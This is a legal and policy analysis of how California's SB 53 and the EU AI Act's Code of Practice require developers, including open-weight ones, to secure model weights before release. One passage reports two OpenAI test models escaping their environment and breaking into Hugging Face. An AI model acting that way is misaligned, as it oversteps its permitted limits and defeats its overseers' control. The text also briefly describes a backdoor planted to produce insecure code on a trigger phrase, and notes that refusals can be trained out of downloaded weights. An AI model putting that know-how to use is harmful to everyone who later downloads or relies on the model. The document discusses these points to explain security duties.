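# Legal duties to secure unreleased model weights, and what they ask of open-weight developers

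## Model weights, open release and the two sets of rules

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others, known as open-weight developers, publish the weights for anyone to download. Since 2025, two sets of rules have covered the security of weights before publication: a California statute, SB 53, and the security commitment in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Both apply only to developers of the most capable models, and neither exempts a developer because it plans to publish its weights.

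### What the files contain and how large they are

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds in text, measures the error in the model's predictions, shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a very large number of times. The result is a long list of numbers and a short description of how the layers fit together. SB 53's legal definition is close to this engineering one. It defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. "Parameter" and "weight" mean the same thing here.

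The size of the file follows from a simple multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes up about 140 gigabytes. One with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which still fits on a portable drive.

Quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the file further. In one common scheme, the software splits the weights into blocks of 32 and works out a scale for each block from its largest weight. Every weight then becomes a whole number between −8 and 7, which needs only four bits. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.32 is stored as 3 and becomes 0.3 when the model runs. The scale takes up 16 bits per block, or half a bit per weight, so the 70-billion-parameter model now needs 4.5 bits per weight, or about 39 gigabytes.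 The rounding reduces accuracy, usually not by much at four bits, and nobody can recover the exact original from the rounded copy, but the copy still works. SB 53's definition contains nothing about precision, so a quantised copy of a covered model most likely still counts as its weights.

These files are small relative to the computation needed to produce them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take a single chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second roughly 3,200 years. Copying the 140-gigabyte file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, and copying the quantised version takes a little over five.

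### Why nobody can recall a published copy

Downloaded weights run on the user's own hardware with no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot cut off access by suspending an account or shutting down a server. It can take down its own download page and ask hosting sites to do the same, which makes the model harder to find. But it cannot reach copies on private disks or on file-sharing networks, where anyone who downloads the model can also distribute it. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a court might enforce it against a company that can be located, but the licence does not remove any copies. The developer can release a better version, but it cannot fix copies already downloaded, and people can keep using those, including copies they have retrained to remove refusals.

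California's legislature has already encountered this limit. SB 1047, SB 53's 2024 predecessor, would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 does not include the requirement.

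### Four states of access

A model can be in any of four states between the end of training and open publication, and people often call more than one of them "released."

| State | Who has the weight files | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held internally | The developer and any cloud company it rents machines from | Nothing | Everything |
| Served through an interface | The same | Send inputs and receive outputs | It can change the model, block a user or end the service |
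| Shared with chosen outsiders | The developer and the testers, customers or hosting partners it picks | Run the model on their own machines, and often inspect or alter it | It can demand deletion, but can rarely prove that deletion happened |
| Published for download | Anyone | Run, copy, alter and pass on | Only its own further distribution |

People often miss the difference between the second and fourth rows of the table. A company can have hundreds of millions of users without any copy of its weights leaving its control, because people who use a model through an interface see only its outputs. For file security, a served model is much closer to an internal one than to an openly released one, although serving it puts the weights on many more machines and so gives a thief more places to try.

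Sharing a model with selected outsiders is the awkward case, and the rules sometimes encourage it. Under the EU Code, developers give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, including ones with minimal safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is already available. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists four ways to provide access: an interface, installation on the evaluator's premises, dedicated hardware, or public distribution. A developer that uses an interface can keep the weights on its own systems, while on-premise installation puts a working copy at the evaluator's site.

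SB 53's categories differ from these four rows. It defines "deploy" to include both serving a model through an interface and publishing it, but to exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. The clause on weight security instead uses the word "unreleased", which the statute never defines.

### California: a published description that binds its author

Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. The central duty applies to large frontier developers, which are those that meet both the training threshold and a revenue test. Each must write a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk and publish it on its website. The seventh of the ten topics the framework must cover is how the developer protects unreleased weights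 against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers disloyal employees as well as hackers.

The act sets no minimum level of protection, but a developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it, which makes the protections described there binding. If a company's framework promises two-person approval for every export of weights, letting one engineer copy them alone breaks the law, even if no statute requires two-person approval. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

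The obvious weakness is that a developer who promises little has few commitments to violate. This was a choice, since SB 1047 would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before training began, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists that requirement among the provisions the legislature dropped. The Forum describes the resulting law as focused on the deployment stage. That is fair for most of the act, but the weight-security topic is an exception because it covers models the developer has yet to release.

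SB 53 sets no effective date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule for ordinary statutes. It also has no grace period for enforcement, so from that day the Attorney General could sue over violations.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without triggering any disclosure duty under SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout development. OpenAI published the request on 21 August, ten days before the legislative session closed. The session produced several AI laws, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*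 (2026) does not list a change to SB 53 among its takeaways, which concern data deletion, independent AI audits, litigation risk, and children's safety and AI transparency. A developer relying on the 2025 wording should still check the current code.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered, though only the legislature can adopt its advice. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Ziosi (2026) treats California's choices in implementing the law as important well beyond the state. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

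### The European Union: a binding duty and a voluntary way to meet it

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must, among other things, "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate". The explanatory text behind it, in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft as things to guard against, and securing the weights as one way of doing so. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

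The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out how a provider can meet Article 55. In the sixth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories undertake to protect their models and infrastructure throughout the "entire model lifecycle", so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one already publicly available for download. For every other model, it applies until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

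Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) noted at the time that Meta had said it would not sign, while Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had voiced support. Meta and Mistral had both published model weights, so open-weight developers were divided on signing.

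A signatory can use the Code to argue that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission can still disagree. CSET described the Code's "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign, meaning that regulators would assume that a signatory who follows the Code also complies with the Act. However, Article 55 only allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. It reserves the presumption for European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Commission requests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms in recital 41 that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removes the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act and leaves it to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

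It is also unclear how early Article 55 begins to apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market, so a provider could argue that it has no duties under Article 55 for a model it has never released. Recital 115 weakens this argument because it extends protection, "if appropriate", to the entire lifecycle. The argument is harder for the Code's signatories to make, because the Code's commitment has no qualifier like "if appropriate".

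The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The recall power is weaker for open-weight models because it can stop the developer's own distribution but can't remove copies that others have already downloaded.

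The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July, days before enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began. It did not change that timetable, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that it neither suspends nor defers the obligations. It did postpone the main rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### A duty that ends on publication day

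For a company that never publishes its weights, these duties amount to ordinary protection of a valuable asset. An open-weight developer, by contrast, must protect its weights from thieves, insiders and accidents only until it chooses to publish them, when the duty ends. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and those of Mistral's Miqu in January 2024, before either rule existed.

A developer must guard weights it plans to release partly because, as the table of states above shows, until publication it can still test the model, fix it, delay its release or decide against publishing at all. A leak permanently removes those choices. Their value depends heavily on what anyone can already download. The EU Code includes that comparison in its exemption for weaker models, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

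## Which developers and models are covered

Both rules set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU, so a model can fall under the EU rule but not California's. California also applies a revenue test, which the EU does not.

### Estimating the operations

A dense model uses all of its weights on every token, meaning every word or word fragment. For such a model, developers use a standard approximation:

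training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, roughly two to run the model forward and four to work out the corrections. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's.

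The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula only for dense models. Many recent open-weight models are "mixtures of experts", which use a small share of their weights for each token, and for these the correct parameter count is the number of weights active per token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total parameter count would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

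A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For example, 30,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of peak would pass the EU threshold in under ten days and California's in about 96. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error if the developer documents its assumptions. SB 53 prescribes no method or margin, so a developer whose estimate is just under California's threshold, at 9 × 10^25, should probably plan as if it were over.

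The EU count includes nearly all computation that makes the model more capable. If a developer trains on synthetic text that it keeps private, it must count the operations used to generate that text, including any text it discarded. Generation uses only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a dense 400-billion-parameter model therefore adds 8 × 10^24 operations, most of the EU threshold, before training begins.

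Testing the finished model doesn't count toward the threshold. If a developer distils a small model from a larger one, which means training the small model to imitate the large one, the large model's training doesn't count toward the small model's total either. This matters for companies that keep their best model private and publish a small one distilled from it.

### California: 10^26 operations, then $500 million

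SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. For example, a start-up might use 9 × 10^25 operations in its main run and another 1.5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Neither stage reaches the 10^26 threshold alone, but together they total 1.05 × 10^26, so the start-up would have what the act calls a frontier model.

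The act applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. A developer is therefore covered as soon as it starts a run that it plans to take past that threshold. It is less clear whether the act also covers the partly trained weights. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model, so a developer could argue that a copy saved at 4 × 10^25 operations meets neither definition. That argument would be a weak basis for a security plan, since the finished weights will usually be stored on the same machines.

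Whether a person counts as a developer also depends on how much computing power that person has itself used or intends to use. The act therefore most likely does not cover a company that downloads somebody else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations.

A frontier developer counts as large, and so must provide the security description, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The definition is not limited to AI revenue or to sales in California, so a small laboratory inside a large retail group would count as large because of the group's sales.

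*DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, but investment does not count as revenue. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and if he controls both, the fund's revenue does count. The calendar-year rule can also change a company's status in the middle of a training run. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

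A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to explain how it protects its weights. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a start-up that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations may not be behind the frontier. A thief could do as much damage with its weights as with those of an equally capable model from a larger company.

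A large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a company can be required to describe security for its private flagship model but not for a smaller model it plans to publish.

### The European Union: a presumption at 10^25

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, unless it can only do a narrow set of tasks. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must then meet Article 55's cybersecurity duty. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this second threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies book computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the training total before the main training run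 starts.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the best models improve, so a developer with a new model at 2 × 10^25 has a better argument in late 2026 than it would have had two years earlier. The provider carries the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on its own safeguards as evidence that the model is harmless. If it succeeds, Article 55 no longer applies to the model, whereas the Code's exemption for models weaker than an existing open-weight model removes only the Code's security measures.

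The technology industry group CCIA called the 10^25 threshold outdated and, as Euronews (2025) reported, regretted that the Commission's proposed amendments to the Act did not raise it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The guidelines use a different test from California's for companies that build on someone else's weights. A company becomes the provider of a modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to make the changes. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold.

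The European Commission's guidelines also affect how early the duty begins, because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run. They count some purely internal uses, such as running processes essential to a service for customers, as placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

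### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and it does not cover the duties in Article 55. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations therefore has to secure the weights before release, even if it then publishes everything under the most permissive licence available.

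Many open-weight licences would not qualify anyway. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the guidelines rule out research-only terms and limits triggered by the number of users. Meta's Llama licences include such a limit, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

Three cases show how the tests combine. The last two are invented.

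| Model | Operations | Group revenue | California security description | EU cybersecurity duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model with Llama 3.1 405B's size and training data, from a large company | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over $500 million | Not for this model | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| A dense 500-billion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens, from a large company | 1.2 × 10^26 | Over $500 million | Yes | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
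| The start-up's model described above | 1.05 × 10^26 | $40 million | No | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |

### Signing the Code, or declining to

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. xAI, which has published the weights of older Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with weights.

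Article 55(1)(d) binds both Mistral, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not, if each has a model with systemic risk. Declining to sign therefore mainly changes how a provider proves compliance. The European Commission expects a non-signatory to report its measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission may reduce the fine for a provider that has followed the Code.

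The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. A non-signatory therefore needs to prepare its own account of how it secures model weights before a request arrives, and the Code is the obvious template even for a company that objects to signing it.

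### Where open-weight developers stand

The estimates below use figures that developers published with each model. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the published figure is 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the estimate assumes the chips ran at half their peak speed. The other estimates use the formula, counting only active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. The estimates cover the main training run and leave out most later reinforcement learning.

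| Developer | On the Code's list, September 2026 | Over $500 million revenue in 2025 | Open-weight model and estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Yes | Llama 3.1 405B (2024): 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Nemotron-4 340B (2024): 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Gemma 3 27B (2025): 2.3 × 10^24 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | gpt-oss-120b (2025): 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Mistral | Yes | Probably not | Mistral Large 3 (2025): no published token count |
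| Alibaba | No | Yes | Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025): 4.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek | No | Unpublished | DeepSeek-V3 (2024): 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot | No | Unpublished | Kimi K2 (2025): 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Zhipu | No | No | GLM-4.5 (2025): 4.4 × 10^24 |

These models are one to two years old, and their successors may well be larger, but the gap to California's threshold is wide. DeepSeek would have needed about three times V3's training compute to cross the EU threshold and about thirty times to cross California's. The two models above 10^25 are both dense models from 2024. The move to mixtures of experts has let developers publish stronger models while staying below 10^25.

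Google and OpenAI are almost certainly large frontier developers because of their private models, whatever the size of the models they publish. Both had frontier safety policies on their websites before SB 53 took effect, as did Meta and Nvidia. Such a policy meets the statute only if it covers all ten required topics, including the security of unreleased weights. When a company has no framework, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or has never reached 10^26 operations, because developers don't have to disclose training compute in the act's transparency reports. California's Department of Technology must consider outside verification when it recommends changes to the definitions.

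### Developers outside California and the EU

The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that supplies a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Under the guidelines, the first upload of a model to a public site for download in the EU counts as supplying it, and the provider is the developer, not the site that hosts the files. A Chinese company that publishes a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations on Hugging Face therefore has the same cybersecurity duty as Mistral, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

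A developer can try to avoid being covered by excluding the EU. If it does so in a "clear and unequivocal way", including for products built on the model, the company that later brings such a product to the EU becomes the provider instead. Under their terms, Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models do not apply in the EU. Meta's Llama 4 licence withholds the models from people and companies based in the EU but lets end users there use products that contain them, which probably falls short of the Commission's test. The guidelines cover exclusion where a developer supplies a company outside the EU, but they leave open whether licence wording is enough when anyone in the EU can download the model.

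Enforcement abroad will be harder than it appears from the legal text. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. A fine is a serious threat to Alibaba, which sells to European customers, but less of a threat to a laboratory with no European assets or income.

SB 53 has no comparable rule on territory. It applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, whether or not they do business in California, so read literally it covers a laboratory in Hangzhou. General legal limits narrow this reach. A California court needs a sufficient connection between the defendant and the state to hear a case, and California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct that happens entirely elsewhere. An office in San Francisco or paying customers in the state would help the Attorney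 General establish that connection. Free downloads from another company's website are weaker evidence, since the developer may not know which downloads come from California.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that "much of that use is hard to track". But the security duty applies before publication, when nobody in California has yet downloaded the model. Once a model enters the EU market, the Commission counts its lifecycle from the main training run, which includes the period before publication. In California, the case against a foreign developer would have to rest on its offices, its customers or an earlier model.

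## The EU exemption for models weaker than one already open

The sixth commitment of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly downloadable parameters. The exemption is a single sentence that does not define "inferior", name any tests or require the AI Office's approval. Signatories decide for themselves whether a model qualifies, and must be able to explain the decision if the AI Office asks.

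Article 55 of the AI Act and the Code's other commitments, including the one on reporting serious incidents, still apply to an exempt model.

### One version against one version

A model usually exists in several versions, such as the raw result of training, a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, and versions tuned for particular jobs. Under the Code's glossary, the exemption compares individual versions, so a developer has to check each of its own separately. A version tuned for biology may need protection even when the general one does not.

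A developer also cannot qualify for the exemption by comparing its model with the combined strengths of several open models. Suppose one open model scores 60 in biology and 50 in hacking, and another scores 50 and 60. A new model that scores 55 in both is not inferior to either one, so the developer still has to protect it, even though a thief could already download a better model for each task.

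Versions saved during training probably count separately too. An early version may be weaker than the best open model and a later one stronger, perhaps within days. The Code lets developers phase in security as capabilities grow, but a developer that expects to overtake the open models needs its controls working first. Encrypting every copy and keeping a register of where each is stored are much harder to start halfway through a training run.

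### What a thief would gain

The EU exempts models weaker than one already open because securing them wouldn't keep a dangerous ability from anyone. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal who wants help with an attack would do better to download it than to break into another company's servers and steal a model that is worse at everything. Securing the weaker model would still protect that company's investment.

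The exemption makes sense for theft but not for tampering. An intruder could alter a weak model before its release, for example by training it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Everyone who later downloads the model is then at risk, even if a stronger open model exists. Open-weight developers are especially exposed, because they would distribute the altered files themselves and could not recall them. The exemption removes all of the sixth commitment's measures, including those against sabotage, such as checking training data for signs of tampering.

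A weaker model can also be cheaper to run. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at eight bits each. Few criminals own hardware that can run it. A slightly weaker model that fits on one ordinary server would be a real gain for them, but the exemption compares only capabilities. An appendix to the Code lists scalability separately, among a model's "affordances", so running costs probably do not count in that comparison.

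### Three readings of "inferior"

"Inferior" could mean worse in every capability, worse on average, or worse in the capabilities that create systemic risk. These readings lead to different results when a model is better than the open one in some capabilities and worse in others, as most are. In the invented example below, biology and hacking are the only capabilities that create systemic risk, and the average is the unweighted mean of the four scores.

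| Model | Biology | Hacking | Translation | Legal drafting | Average | Every capability | On average | Risky capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model | 60 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 70 | – | – | – |
| A, strong in biology | 68 | 42 | 72 | 82 | 66 | Bound | Exempt | Bound |
| B, strong in hacking | 52 | 58 | 70 | 80 | 65 | Bound | Exempt | Bound |
| C, strong in translation | 54 | 44 | 84 | 82 | 66 | Bound | Exempt | Exempt |
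| D, strong in office work | 58 | 48 | 92 | 94 | 73 | Bound | Bound | Exempt |

The average reading is the easiest to apply, because several organisations publish overall rankings, but it fails on models A and B. Under this reading, the Code would not require model A's developer to protect it, even though anyone who stole it would have a better biology assistant than any model available for download.

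Requiring a model to be worse in every capability avoids that result but makes the exemption very hard to use. Model C would not qualify because of its translation skills, which don't help an attacker. Test scores are also noisy. Suppose a model is slightly weaker at everything, but each test has a 10% chance of ranking it higher. It would score lower on all of 12 independent tests only 28% of the time (0.9^12), and adding more tests would reduce that percentage.

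The third reading fits the Code best. Under one of its recitals, signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also lists capabilities that can give rise to these risks. That list is broader than the example suggests and includes using tools, planning over long periods and automating AI research, so a developer can't ignore ordinary coding tests.

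A neighbouring rule in the Code allows lighter evaluation of a "similarly safe or safer" model if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are "all lower than or equal to" those of a reference model. The security exemption leaves out the word "all", which suggests that the drafters did not require a model to be inferior in every capability. But the neighbouring rule also allows ties and small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The security exemption has no such allowance, and a model that equals the best open one is not inferior to it.

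A cautious developer would therefore claim the exemption only if its model scores below a single open version on every risk-related test, by more than the margin of error. It should test both models with their refusals removed, because a thief can train those away. The open model's weights are public, so the developer can run these tests itself if it has the hardware.

### The strongest open models in late 2026

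The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks large open models on a Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability drawn from many tests. These were its leaders before Amazon released its Ergo model in December:

| Model | Developer | Progress Index score | Parameters (active per token) |
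|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 341 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 327 | 774 billion (50 billion) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 324 | 552 billion (16 billion) |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 323 | 753 billion (40 billion) |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 322 | 560 billion (25 billion) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 321 | 1 trillion (42 billion) |

K3.1 Pro is well ahead of the rest, so on the average reading this one release sets the threshold for every developer. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot offered the model through its apps and programming interface in October but promised to release the weights by 4 November. K3.1 Pro could not exempt any model until its weights were online, however high its scores were. Its licence doesn't matter, because the exemption requires downloadable parameters but not open-source terms.

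Some of these models may not count, because the Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and that apparently applies to the open model in the comparison too. K3.1 Pro would pass the EU's compute threshold for that class after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for the much smaller Kimi K2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 16 billion active parameters, would need about 104 trillion. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for its capabilities, but K3.1 Pro is the safer comparison for a developer claiming the exemption.

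The best model overall is not necessarily the best at hacking. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, as Maier describes. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it did so by cutting hacking data. In an October test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits before users had received the fixes. GLM-5.3 may therefore be the more useful comparison for hacking, although it scores 18 points lower overall. On the risk-based reading, Moonshot's decision to make the leading open model worse at hacking has the side effect of leaving more of other companies' models bound by the Code.

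### Which developers the exemption frees

Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and a dozen other models on 12 tests of coding, science, machine learning and office work. The table below shows how often some of those models beat K3.1 Pro. All four developers in the table signed the Code in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Tests on which it beats K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Published | 0 of 12 |
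| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Private | 0 of 12 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Private | 1 of 12 |
| Ergo | Amazon | Published | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Private | 7 of 12 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Private | 10 of 12 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Private | 10 of 12 |

Mistral benefits most clearly from the exemption. It no longer has to secure the weights of Large 4, because they are already public. An unreleased successor of similar strength would trail K3.1 Pro on all of these tests, so Mistral's models would have to improve a great deal before they lost the exemption.

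Ergo is a close case. It beat K3.1 Pro on four tests, all in coding, and three of those were Amazon's own internal tests. Before Amazon published it on 1 December, Ergo would probably have been exempt if models are compared on their average capability, but bound if an exempt model must be weaker in every capability. The 12 scores don't show whether any of these models would be exempt on the risk-based reading, because none of the tests measure help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

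GPT-6 Astra gives a stronger reason not to rely on averages. It beats K3.1 Pro on most of Amazon's tests, but *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken it on the Intelligence Index, another overall ranking from Artificial Analysis. If "weaker" means having a lower average score, that ranking would exempt OpenAI from the Code's security measures for GPT-6 Astra.

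Chinese models were far behind US models in hacking as recently as July, when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly evaluated the earlier Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit, while the leading US models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. An overall ranking can also understate an open model's hacking ability. The American body, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall, but in hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, which came out two months after GPT-5.2.

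Private models become more likely to qualify for the exemption as they age. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. At that average lag, a company that keeps its flagship model private could expect the Code's security commitment to stop applying to that model within months because of a competitor's open-weight release.

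The exemption does not cover a developer that aims to publish the world's best open model. Its model is more capable than any the public can download, so the developer must secure the weights until it publishes them. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are in or near that position, but they have not signed the Code of Practice, so its security commitment does not bind them. They could still compare their models with open ones to defend their security under Article 55, though the Commission would not have to accept that argument.

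### Whether a leaked model counts

A leaked model most likely counts as an open model under the exemption, which does not require the owner to have consented to the release. The drafters were aware of the difference between authorised and unauthorised releases, because the paragraph just before the exemption refers to "unauthorised releases". The reasoning about thieves also applies to leaked models, since a thief gains nothing by stealing a model weaker than one already circulating widely.

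The best argument against this is the next paragraph of the Code, which says in nearly the same words that the security duty ends when a model's parameters become publicly downloadable. If a leak counts under one paragraph, it presumably counts under the other, and a developer could then escape its security duty because its own carelessness led to a leak. The AI Office could avoid that result by reading both paragraphs as covering only deliberate publication.

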